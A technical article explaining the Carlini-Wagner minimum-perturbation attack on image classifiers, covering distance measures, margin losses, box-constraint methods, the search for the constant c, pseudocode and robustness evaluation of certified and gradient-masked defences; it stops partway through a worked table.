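# Carlini-Wagner attacks and their use in testing certified and gradient-masked defences

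## What a smallest-perturbation attack measures

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change, or perturbation, to a trained neural network's input, usually an image, that makes the network give a wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) proposed it as a benchmark for defences, which are methods meant to make networks harder to fool. The result of interest is the size of the perturbation. If a change too faint to see flips the label, the network is not robust around that image, even if it is accurate on ordinary test data.

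### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that assigns one of $m$ labels to an input $x$. For images, $x$ is a list of pixel intensities, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test set, has 28 × 28 = 784 of them. The network first computes one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits, $Z(x)_1, \dots, Z(x)_m$. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

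$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which also has the highest logit. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The usual measure of how wrong a prediction is during training is cross-entropy, $-\log F(x)_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. In the example, it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training lowers this loss using its gradient with respect to the network's weights. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the pixels instead.

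An adversarial example is an input $x'$ close to $x$ that the classifier labels wrongly. This assumes that such a small change does not alter the true class. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular wrong label $t$.

Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the architecture and every parameter and can therefore compute gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defends this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a designer should not count on keeping the algorithm secret. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands attackers who can only send queries, but the reverse does not hold.

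### Measuring the size of a change

Three distances are commonly used to define how close $x'$ is to $x$, each measuring the size of the perturbation $\delta = x' - x$. The $L_0$ distance is the number of coordinates that changed, $L_2$ is the Euclidean length $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single coordinate.

Take an image of four pixels and two perturbations, $a = (0.3,\ 0,\ -0.4,\ 0)$ and $b = (0.3,\ 0.3,\ 0.3,\ 0.3)$.

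| Distance | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 2 | 4 |
| $L_2$ | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Perturbation $a$ is smaller in $L_0$ and $L_2$, and larger in $L_\infty$. "The smallest perturbation" therefore depends on the distance chosen, and sizes measured with different distances are not directly comparable. An image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 coordinates. Changing every one of them by 8/255, about 0.031, gives an $L_2$ length of about 1.74. Carlini and Wagner use these three distances because earlier attacks and defences did, and they do not claim that any of them matches human perception.

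### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

A fixed-budget attack starts from a permitted size $\varepsilon$ and looks for any misclassification within it. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train sturdier ones. For an $L_\infty$ budget it repeats the update

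$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^k + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^k, y))\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss (normally cross-entropy), $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection, which moves any pixel that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. The plus sign is there because the attacker wants the loss on the correct label to rise. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. Three steps in the same direction take it to 0.53; a fourth takes it to 0.54 and the projection returns it to 0.53. A further clip keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

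PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and repeated runs from new starts guard against an unlucky one. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But they tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and the evidence does not apply to a defence that masks its gradients.

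A minimum-norm attack has no $\varepsilon$. It tries to solve

$$\min_{\delta} \ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

where $C$ is the predicted label and $p$ is 0, 2 or $\infty$. In the targeted version the condition becomes $C(x+\delta) = t$. The last condition, known as the box constraint, keeps the result a valid image. The awkward part is the condition on the label, which jumps from false to true at the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted class changes) and has no useful gradient on either side. Practical attacks replace it with a smoother quantity, and the Carlini-Wagner attack uses a loss on the logits, the margin loss.

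The choice of target strongly affects the distance. Carlini and Wagner ran only targeted attacks. With their best loss on MNIST, the mean $L_2$ distance was 1.94 for the easiest wrong class, 3.47 for a randomly chosen one and 6.03 for the hardest. The smallest untargeted perturbation is by definition the smallest over all targets, so the same network will look more robust in a paper that reports random targets than in one that reports untargeted results.

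### The robustness curve

PGD produces a yes or no for each image at one value of $\varepsilon$, and the tester adds these up into a robust accuracy, the share of images that the attack failed to turn. A minimum-norm attack produces a distance for each image, and those distances fix the accuracy at every $\varepsilon$ at once. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the resulting robustness curve as

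$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[d(x_i) > \varepsilon\big]$$

where $d(x_i)$ is the distance that the attack found for image $i$, and the bracket counts 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. An image that the network gets wrong from the start has distance zero.

Suppose five test images have distances 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.1. The robust-accuracy curve starts at 80%, falls to 60% at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and to 20% at 0.5, and reaches zero at 1.1. If the attack finds no adversarial example for an image, that image has no finite distance and counts as robust at every $\varepsilon$. A curve that flattens out above zero may therefore mean only that some attack runs failed.

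Accuracy at a single budget can rank models misleadingly. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured several published CIFAR-10 models, with PGD for $L_\infty$ and the Carlini-Wagner attack for $L_2$. They plot the error, so their curves rise where the ones here fall. Converted to accuracy, some of their $L_\infty$ results are:

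| $L_\infty$ budget | Standard training | Adversarial training | Robust-loss training | Margin training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 9% |

Adversarial training fits the network to attacked images. Robust-loss training minimises a bound on the worst loss within a budget, and the margin method in the last column pushes decision boundaries away from the data under several distance measures at once. Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 but last among the three robust methods at 8/255. Both budgets are within the usual range for CIFAR-10 papers. But Risse and colleagues checked 22 robustness papers from three conferences and found that 12 gave results at only one budget.

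A defence's rank can still depend on the perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues re-ranked defences with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, at budgets other than the one that the public leaderboard RobustBench uses. Under $L_2$, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by five places or more.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots accuracy against $\varepsilon$ and, in a second curve, against the number of attack steps. The second curve distinguishes a model that fails after 10 steps from one that fails after 100, even when their final accuracy is the same.

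### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from certificates

The size of the true smallest perturbation, $d^*(x)$, normally can't be computed for a large network. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of size $d$, then $d^*(x)$ is at most $d$, though there may be a smaller perturbation that the search missed. This upper bound holds whether the perturbation came from PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack or a lucky guess. A failed attack gives no bound on $d^*(x)$.

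A certificate works from the other side. It is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size $r$, the certified radius, changes the label of a given input. Together the two give

$$r \le d^*(x) \le d$$

If the certified radius is 0.25 and the attack finds an adversarial example at 0.80, the true minimum is somewhere between them. The gap may come from a loose proof, a weak attack or both, and only a better proof or a better attack can narrow it. Similarly, for a given set of images, the true curve lies at or above the curve from certificates and at or below the curve from an attack. Any error in the attack results therefore makes the defence look stronger than it is. Carlini and Wagner point out that an upper bound from an attack that often fails may be useless.

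Certified defences are models designed to make such a certificate computable for each input. One method is robust-loss training, which minimises a bound that can also serve as a proof. Another is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input, takes the majority label and calculates a radius from the size of the majority. Because the vote is a sample, its certificate holds only with a stated high probability. Any certificate covers one input and one distance, and guarantees only that the label stays the same, so it counts towards accuracy only if the label was right. Proofs are also harder to obtain than attacks, and the certified radius can be far below the true minimum.

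Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The gradient may be zero almost everywhere, or random, or may point in an unhelpful direction. PGD then stalls, and the measured robust accuracy is high. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about the defence can often get around it by estimating the direction from the model's outputs on queries or by following the gradient of a different loss. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but when Carlini and Wagner tested it, their own attacks succeeded on every image. A minimum-norm attack also follows gradients, so on a masked model it may return a perturbation far larger than necessary, or none.

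### The 2013 attack that Carlini and Wagner rebuilt

The search for a smallest perturbation is older than PGD. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced the term "adversarial example", posed the targeted $L_2$ problem with its box constraint. They judged an exact solution too hard in general and replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

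$$\min_{r} \ c\,\|r\| + \mathrm{loss}(x + r,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $r$ is the perturbation, and the loss is low when the network assigns $x + r$ to the target class $t$. The formula doesn't specify the loss, but cross-entropy became the usual choice. The weight $c$ controls how heavily distance is penalised. If it is too high, the optimiser barely changes the input and the label stays the same. If it is too low, the optimiser reaches the target class with a larger perturbation than necessary. The method therefore runs a line search over $c$, solving the problem for each value, and keeps the closest adversarial example.

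Each of those solves used box-constrained L-BFGS. This optimiser estimates the objective's curvature from recent gradients, which lets it choose better step directions than plain gradient descent. The box constraint keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Szegedy and colleagues observe that the procedure would be exact if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest value. Neural network losses are not convex, so the result is an approximation.

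The attack found close adversarial examples for every image tested on every network. On one small MNIST network, the average distortion needed to bring accuracy to zero was 0.058 per pixel (a root mean square, equal to an $L_2$ distance of about 1.6). By contrast, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left about half of the digits in a comparison correctly labelled, although a person could hardly read them.

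Tabacof and Valle (2015) described the line search in detail in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*. They used cross-entropy as the loss and put the weight on the loss instead of the distance, so that a weight of zero always fails. Their algorithm doubles a tiny starting weight until the attack succeeds, then bisects between the last failure and the last success. It starts each new optimization from the previous perturbation to save time.

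Solving the optimization problem repeatedly is slow. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that L-BFGS found adversarial examples reliably but required too much computation to make training on them practical. Much of the work that followed developed faster attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single PGD-style step and does not search for the smallest perturbation.

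Carlini and Wagner returned to the 2013 problem and changed the loss, the optimiser and the treatment of the box constraint. They released their paper as a preprint in 2016 and presented it in May 2017 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in San Jose, where it won the Distinguished Student Paper Award. The symposium's European counterpart had rejected an earlier submission, as Carlini (2022) recalls in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*. The paper did not name the attack, but at Berkeley they called it the "optimization attack". Carlini thinks PGD deserved to overtake it as the standard method because PGD is simpler.

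One difference in notation causes trouble for anyone who reads the two papers side by side. Carlini and Wagner minimise

$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

where $f$ is the loss, so their $c$ multiplies the loss and a larger value pushes harder for misclassification. In the formula of Szegedy and colleagues a larger $c$ pushes harder for a small perturbation. With the same distance and the same loss, one constant is the reciprocal of the other, and 0.1 in the 2013 form is 10 in the 2016 form. The 2013 text adds to the confusion by asking for the minimum $c$ that succeeds. That instruction fits a weight on the loss. With the weight on the distance, as printed, the closest adversarial example comes from the largest $c$ that still succeeds.

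## Turning misclassification into a loss that gradient descent can minimise

The penalty form of the problem leaves one part open: the function $f$ that takes the place of the condition "the network labels $x+\delta$ as $t$". Carlini and Wagner required that

$$C(x+\delta) = t \quad \text{if and only if} \quad f(x+\delta) \le 0$$

The function $f$ is positive while the attack is failing and zero or negative once it has succeeded. Carlini and Wagner state that for some $c > 0$, minimising $\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$ over valid images has the same solution as minimising the distance subject to $f \le 0$. If $f$ is exactly zero throughout the target class, a very large $c$ also works in principle, because moving further into the class no longer lowers $f$. In practice, gradient descent with a large $c$ follows the direction in which $f$ falls fastest and ignores the distance, so the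 attack still has to search for a good value of $c$.

### The seven candidates

Carlini and Wagner compared seven functions. In the table, $F$ is a probability, $Z$ is a logit, and $\mathrm{loss}_{F,t}$ is the cross-entropy with $t$ as the label. $(e)^+$ means $\max(e, 0)$, and softplus, $\log(1+\exp(z))$, is a smooth version of it.

| Loss | As printed |
|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $-\mathrm{loss}_{F,t}(x') + 1$ |
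| $f_2$ | $(\max_{i \ne t} F(x')_i - F(x')_t)^+$ |
| $f_3$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(\max_{i \ne t} F(x')_i - F(x')_t) - \log 2$ |
| $f_4$ | $(0.5 - F(x')_t)^+$ |
| $f_5$ | $-\log(2F(x')_t - 2)$ |
| $f_6$ | $(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t)^+$ |
| $f_7$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t) - \log 2$ |

As printed, $f_1$ and $f_5$ cannot be right. $f_1$ is about 0.89 when the target has probability 0.9 and the attack has succeeded, but about −3.6 when the target has probability 0.01 and the attack has failed. Minimising it would therefore drive the image away from the target. $f_5$ is undefined everywhere, because a probability is at most 1 and so the quantity inside the logarithm is never above zero.

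The paper's first version posed the problem without a target, and its formulas used the probability of the correct class $s$. In that version, $f_1$ was $-\mathrm{loss}_{F,s} + 1$ and $f_5$ was $-\log(2 - 2F_s)$, which both correctly decrease as that probability falls. The error probably arose when these two formulas were converted for the later version, which uses a target class.

$f_5$ was evidently meant to be $-\log(2F_t)$, which reaches zero when the target's probability is one half. The sign of $f_1$ has to change, giving $\mathrm{loss}_{F,t}$ minus a constant. With a constant of 1, the function would reach zero at a target probability of 0.37, when another class could still have a higher probability, so $\log 2$ is the safer choice. But this makes the repaired $f_1$ identical to the repaired $f_5$. Even with a different constant, the two would have the same gradient and should lead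 to the same adversarial examples. The published results for $f_1$ and $f_5$ differ clearly, so at least one of the functions that Carlini and Wagner ran was probably different from its repaired version.

A smaller discrepancy affects $f_4$ and the repaired $f_5$. Both guarantee success when they reach zero, but they can still be positive when the attack has already succeeded. This happens, for example, when the target wins with a probability of 0.4 and its rivals have 0.3 each.

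### Why a loss on probabilities suits no fixed c

The constant $c$ sets the weight of the loss $f$ relative to distance for the whole descent. A single value works throughout only if the slope of $f$ stays roughly the same from the clean image to the decision boundary.

Carlini and Wagner found an adversarial example for each of the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, then measured how the network's outputs changed along the straight line from the image to its adversarial example. The target class's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The softmax turns a steady rise in a logit into an S-shaped rise in probability, which is nearly flat at first and steep around the decision boundary. They measured this only along straight lines, and an optimiser may take a less direct path.

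The effect is easiest to see with only two classes. If the correct class leads the target by $g$ logits, then $F_t = 1/(1+e^g)$. The table gives the slope of each loss, meaning the rate at which it falls per logit as the lead shrinks. The slopes at $g = 0$ are measured as the lead approaches zero, just before the input crosses the boundary.

| Lead $g$ | $f_4$ | First version's $f_1$ | Repaired $f_5$ | $f_6$ |
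|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (clean image) | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0 (boundary) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −7 (well past it) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0009 | 0 |

A small step of length $h$ away from the clean image adds $h$ to the distance and lowers the loss term by at most $c\,|\nabla f|\,h$. The step pays only if

$$c > \frac{1}{|\nabla f(x)|}$$

Carlini and Wagner report that the gradient averaged $2^{-20}$ around the clean image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. The small gradient around the clean image requires a $c$ of about a million. Near the boundary, the loss term then outweighs the distance by roughly 500,000 to 1, and gradient descent overshoots. When they tried constants from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, the average $c$ for $f_4$ was indeed $10^6$. They present this argument as one about $f_4$ but write $f_1$ in the equations,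 adding that the reasoning for the two is similar.

If the distance is squared, as in the final $L_2$ attack, it has no slope at the starting point, so any positive $c$ produces some movement. But with a gradient of $2^{-20}$ and $c = 1$, the descent stalls after a distance of only about 0.0000005.

The argument holds for $f_4$ and for cross-entropy on the correct class, which is $f_1$ in the first version of the paper. As the last row of the table shows, $f_1$ also keeps falling at its full rate after the label has changed. It has no lower limit, and the first version gives this as the reason for adversarial examples that are "very strong, but very distant". The argument does not hold for cross-entropy on the target class, because the logarithm undoes the exponential in the softmax, so the slope at the clean image is close to 1 and the loss does not start out flat.

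Computer arithmetic also introduces errors into cross-entropy gradients. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu (2025) analysed these errors separately for targeted and untargeted attacks, and for successful and unsuccessful ones. Yu traces them to rounding and to underflow, where a number too small for the computer to store becomes zero. Multiplying the logits by a suitable factor before the softmax reduces these errors. Yu reports that cross-entropy rescaled this way gave stronger attacks than the Carlini-Wagner loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If that result holds up, much of cross-entropy's weakness comes from the scale of the logits and can be corrected.

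### The margin loss and the confidence κ

Carlini and Wagner built their final attack on $f_6$, with one added parameter:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The margin loss is the strongest competing logit minus the target's logit, with a minimum of $-\kappa$, so it stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$.

Suppose an image has logits 5.0, 3.2 and 1.0 and the second class is the target. The strongest competitor is the first class, so the loss is 5.0 − 3.2 = 1.8. After some steps the logits are 4.1, 4.6 and 0.9, and the difference is 4.1 − 4.6 = −0.5. With $\kappa = 0$ the loss is 0 and can't fall further, so only the distance term affects the next step, and it moves the image back towards the original. With $\kappa = 2$ the loss is −0.5 and can still fall, so gradient descent continues to increase the target's lead. If the logits reach 3.4, 5.9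 and 0.8, the target leads by 2.5 and the loss is at its minimum of −2.

The floor also makes the attack less sensitive to $c$. If a lead starts at 4 logits and shrinks by 8 for each unit of $L_2$ distance, the boundary lies at a distance of 0.5. Minimising the squared distance plus $c$ times the margin loss gives exactly 0.5 for every $c$ from 0.125 upwards. With cross-entropy on the target, and again only two classes, $c = 0.25$ also gives 0.5, but $c = 1$ gives 0.69 and $c = 10$ gives 0.96. A careful search for $c$ can correct this overshoot, which the margin loss mostly avoids. These distances are exact minima, which gradient descent may miss when $c$ is very large.

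In an untargeted attack, the correct class $y$ takes the competitor's place, and the attacker minimises $Z_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i$, with the same floor. This margin is positive if the image is classified correctly and negative if it is not. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) writes the margin with the opposite sign and proves that the values for correct and incorrect classifications overlap only at zero.

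Cross-entropy can be higher at a correctly classified point than at a misclassified one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a counterexample, shown here with ten classes. At point A the correct class has probability 0.11, one other class has 0.09 and the remaining eight have 0.10 each. At point B the correct class has 0.49, one other class has 0.51 and the rest have zero. Only B is misclassified, but the cross-entropy on the correct class is 2.21 at A and 0.71 at B, so an attacker who maximises it chooses A and misses the adversarial example. A margin loss is higher at B, which is one reason to run PGD with a margin loss as well as with cross-entropy.

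A tie is still ambiguous, because a gap of exactly zero satisfies $f \le 0$ without giving the target the sole highest score. The published code for the $L_0$ version of the attack, *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), adds 0.01 to the gap before cutting it off at zero. The result differs from the margin loss with $\kappa = 0.01$ only by a constant.

$\kappa$ is measured in logits. A lead of $\kappa$ makes the target's probability $e^\kappa$ times that of the runner-up, about 7 times for $\kappa = 2$ and about 150 times for $\kappa = 5$. The same $\kappa$ is not comparable between models whose logits differ in scale. Multiplying every logit of a network by 10 leaves the labels and decision boundaries unchanged but makes all the gaps ten times larger. A lead of 5 on the rescaled network corresponds to a lead of 0.5 on the original, so it takes a much smaller perturbation to reach than the same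 lead on the original. Defensive distillation, for instance, produces unusually large logits. With $\kappa = 0$ the scale matters less, because multiplying the loss by 10 has the same effect as multiplying $c$ by 10, and the search for $c$ can compensate. The search does not adjust $\kappa$, so a study that sets $\kappa$ above zero on several models should also report how far the top class usually leads on clean images.

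Carlini and Wagner used $\kappa = 0$ to measure the smallest perturbation. Larger values serve mainly to test whether an adversarial example made on one network also works on another. The distance found with a large $\kappa$ is still an upper bound on the true minimum, but a needlessly loose one.

All of this assumes that the attack receives logits. Carlini (2016) tells users of the code to supply the network without its softmax layer. If they pass in probabilities by mistake, $f_6$ turns into $f_2$. The $L_0$ code stops with an error when all outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, unless the user has switched that check off.

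### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

The objective is still subject to the box constraint. L-BFGS-B, the solver used in the 2013 attack, handles this constraint directly, but most optimisers for neural networks do not. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to enforce it with these other optimisers.

Projection works as it does in PGD, except that the only limits are 0 and 1. It can interfere with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, such as Adam, which sizes each step using running averages of past gradients. Projection changes the position but not these averages, which still reflect the step as it was before projection.

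Clipping lets the optimiser's variables leave the range and restricts only the network's input, replacing $f(x+\delta)$ with $f(\min(\max(x+\delta, 0), 1))$. If a pixel has drifted to 1.3, the network receives 1.0, and a small change to the pixel has no effect on $f$. The derivative of $f$ with respect to that pixel is therefore zero, even if a much lower pixel value would reduce $f$.

The third method is a change of variables. The optimiser works on a new variable $w$, which can take any value, and computes the pixels from it:

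$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel lies between 0 and 1 and the constraint disappears. For the $L_2$ distance, the complete attack minimises

$$\Big\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\Big\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\Big)$$

Any gradient-based optimiser can run on this, and the distance still refers to actual pixels. The price shows in the derivative. Writing $x'_i$ for the current pixel value,

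$$\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial w_i} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \tanh^2(w_i)\big) = 2x'_i(1 - x'_i)$$

This factor multiplies every gradient that reaches $w$. It is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, 0.18 at a value of 0.1, and about 0.02 at 0.01. It is zero for pure black or white, where $w$ is infinite, so a pixel that started exactly there could never move.

Carlini's code stores pixels between −0.5 and 0.5 and computes the starting point as $\mathrm{arctanh}(1.999999\,x)$. The factor is slightly less than 2, so a black pixel starts at $w \approx -7.6$ instead of minus infinity. The derivative of the pixel value with respect to $w$ is about 0.0000005 there, a million times smaller than for mid-grey.

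Adam partly compensates for this by dividing each step by the recent size of the gradient, but brightening a black pixel by 0.1 still requires a change of 6.5 in $w$, compared with 0.2 for a mid-grey pixel. At the code's learning rate of 0.01, these changes take roughly 650 and 20 full-sized steps, and the default limit is 1,000. An attack with few iterations may therefore leave black and white pixels almost unchanged even when changing them would help. Images with large black areas, such as MNIST digits, are the most affected.

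### The comparison of losses and box methods

Carlini and Wagner tested every loss with every box method on 1,000 instances. For each instance they ran 20 rounds of binary search over $c$, with 10,000 Adam steps per round. They report the mean $L_2$ distance of the adversarial examples and the share of instances on which the attack succeeded. The figures below are for MNIST with a randomly chosen target; the losses ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

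| Loss | Change of variables | Clipping | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| $f_2$ | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| $f_3$ | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| $f_4$ | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| $f_5$ | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| $f_6$ | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| $f_7$ | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

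The three losses that often failed, $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$, all work directly on probabilities, as expected from the argument about slopes. Among the losses that always succeeded, $f_6$ has the lowest mean in every column, but only by 1 to 3 per cent compared with $f_5$ and $f_7$. If $f_5$ was run in its repaired form, cross-entropy on the target is almost as good as the margin loss on an ordinary network.

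$f_1$ did about 20 to 27 per cent worse than $f_6$, and Carlini and Wagner concluded that cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, was a poor objective. Because of the misprint, it is unclear which cross-entropy they tested. The untargeted results in the paper's first version are easier to interpret, since the formulas there make sense. With the change of variables, attacks using cross-entropy on the correct class needed a mean distance of 2.03, against 1.11 for both $f_5$ and $f_6$. This supports the slope explanation, because $f_5$ is also the logarithm of a probability but starts out steep.

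The choice of box method made less difference. With $f_6$, clipping produced distances about a fifth larger than the other two methods. Projection did slightly better than the change of variables, with a distance of 3.41 against 3.47, even though Adam uses momentum. The final attack uses the change of variables, but these results give no strong reason to prefer it. Black pixels do not seem to have hurt the change of variables much, though 10,000 steps per round is generous.

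The mean distances for $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ need care because they cover only successful runs. With the change of variables, $f_2$ has the lowest mean, 3.22, but it found no adversarial example for 56 per cent of instances. Those were probably the harder ones, and leaving them out lowers the mean. With the hardest class as the target, ranking the losses by mean distance would put $f_2$ first at 2.93, although it succeeded on only 18 per cent of instances. The loss $f_6$ never failed and averaged 6.03.

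Comparing two attacks only on the instances where both succeeded removes this bias but ignores the rest. Another option is to treat every failure as an infinite distance and report the median, which stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the instances. With the change of variables, $f_2$ has an infinite median for a random target.

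## Running the solver: the search for c, the step schedule and the other distances

Carlini and Wagner fix every part of the objective in advance except the constant $c$. Their attack searches for $c$ in an outer loop that tries one value after another. For each value, an inner loop runs Adam on the objective. The attack returns the closest adversarial example found in any run.

### The L2 attack as pseudocode

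Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, implemented the two loops below. The random restarts, the rounding and the repair come from the paper.

```
inputs: image x, target t, confidence κ,
        K values of c, N steps per run, R random restarts

lower ← 0;  upper ← none;  c ← 0.001
best ← none;  best_dist ← infinity

repeat K times:
    success ← false
    for each start in {x, R random points near x}:
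        w ← arctanh(2·start − 1), shrunk slightly to stay finite
        reset Adam
        for step = 1 to N:
            x' ← (tanh(w) + 1) / 2
            margin ← max over i≠t of Z(x')_i, minus Z(x')_t
            loss ← ||x' − x||² + c · max(margin, −κ)
            if t is the top class with a lead of κ:
                success ← true
                if ||x' − x|| < best_dist:
                    best ← x';  best_dist ← ||x' − x||
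            every N/10 steps (optional):
                stop this run if loss fell by less than 0.01%
            w ← one Adam step on the gradient of loss
    if success: upper ← c      else: lower ← c
    if upper exists: c ← (lower + upper) / 2
    else:            c ← 10 · c

round best to 256 levels per channel
while the label is not t:
    change one pixel value by one level, choosing the
    change that lowers the margin most
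return best
```

The attack checks every step for a new best result, because the last step of a run often doesn't give the closest one. For each new $c$, the attack restarts from the clean image with a fresh optimiser, whereas Tabacof and Valle's line search carried the perturbation over. When the code attacks a batch of images in parallel, it searches for $c$ separately for each image.

Early stopping saves the most time when $c$ is far too small, because the run settles quickly near the clean image and the check ends it after 10% to 20% of its steps. But the check can also end a run too early. Some copies of the file compare the first loss, summed over the whole batch, with a fixed value of 1,000,000. A batch of 100 images with $c = 1{,}000$ and leads of 15 logits starts at 1.5 million, so the run ends after one step and the search records 100 failures. A pull request to the repository,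 listed in Ecosyste.ms' *carlini/nn_robust_attacks issues and pull requests*, proposed a different initial value for this reason.

Random restarts are meant to help when gradient descent gets stuck in a poor local minimum. Carlini and Wagner draw each new start uniformly from a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the distance from that image to the closest adversarial example found so far. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. For an MNIST image, which has 784 coordinates, more than 99.9% of starting points are at over 99% of the full radius. A restart therefore begins in a random direction, about as far from the original image as the best adversarial example so far. *l2_attack.py* does not include restarts.

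### Rounding to real pixel values

An image file stores each intensity as one of 256 levels, while the optimiser works with continuous values. Rounding moves a pixel by at most half a level, about 0.002, but the solution lies at the decision boundary, so even this small shift can undo the attack. When that happens, Carlini and Wagner run a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, and they report that it never failed. They do not say how the search chooses the pixel, so the rule in the pseudocode is only one reasonable choice.

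Rounding matters more as the perturbation gets smaller. Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely affects the fast gradient sign method at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where each pixel moves by about 25 levels. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their untargeted $L_2$ attack needed a mean distance of only 0.32. The network they attacked, Inception v3, takes 299 × 299 colour images, which have 268,203 coordinates. If the perturbation were spread evenly, each coordinate would change by about a sixth of a level, and rounding would erase the change. Real perturbations are uneven, so some of the change survives, but the repair step is clearly needed.

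Carlini and Wagner's published success rates include rounding and repair, but their code leaves this step to the user. *l2_attack.py* returns unrounded images, and the sample script supplied with it, *test_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), measures the distortion without rounding. In an early issue listed by Ecosyste.ms, a user reported that saving the images to disk damaged the perturbations. A distance reported for real image files should be measured after rounding and repair, and the label should be checked again on the saved file.

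### A worked example of the search for c

Take an input with two coordinates and a margin of 4. The margin falls by 2 for each unit of movement along the first coordinate and does not respond to the second. Leaving out the box constraint, the decision boundary is at a distance of 2, and the attack minimises

$$\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + c \cdot \max(4 - 2\delta_1,\ 0)$$

The second coordinate stays at zero, since moving it only adds distance. Before the boundary, the slope in $\delta_1$ is $2\delta_1 - 2c$, which is zero at $\delta_1 = c$. If $c$ is below 2, the descent therefore stops at a distance of $c$, where the margin is still $4 - 2c$. For any $c$ of 2 or more, it reaches the boundary, at a distance of 2.

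With the starting value and the update rule of *l2_attack.py*, nine outer steps go as follows:

| Outer step | $c$ | Distance at rest | Margin left | Result | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 3.998 | fails | × 10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.98 | fails | × 10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.8 | fails | × 10 |
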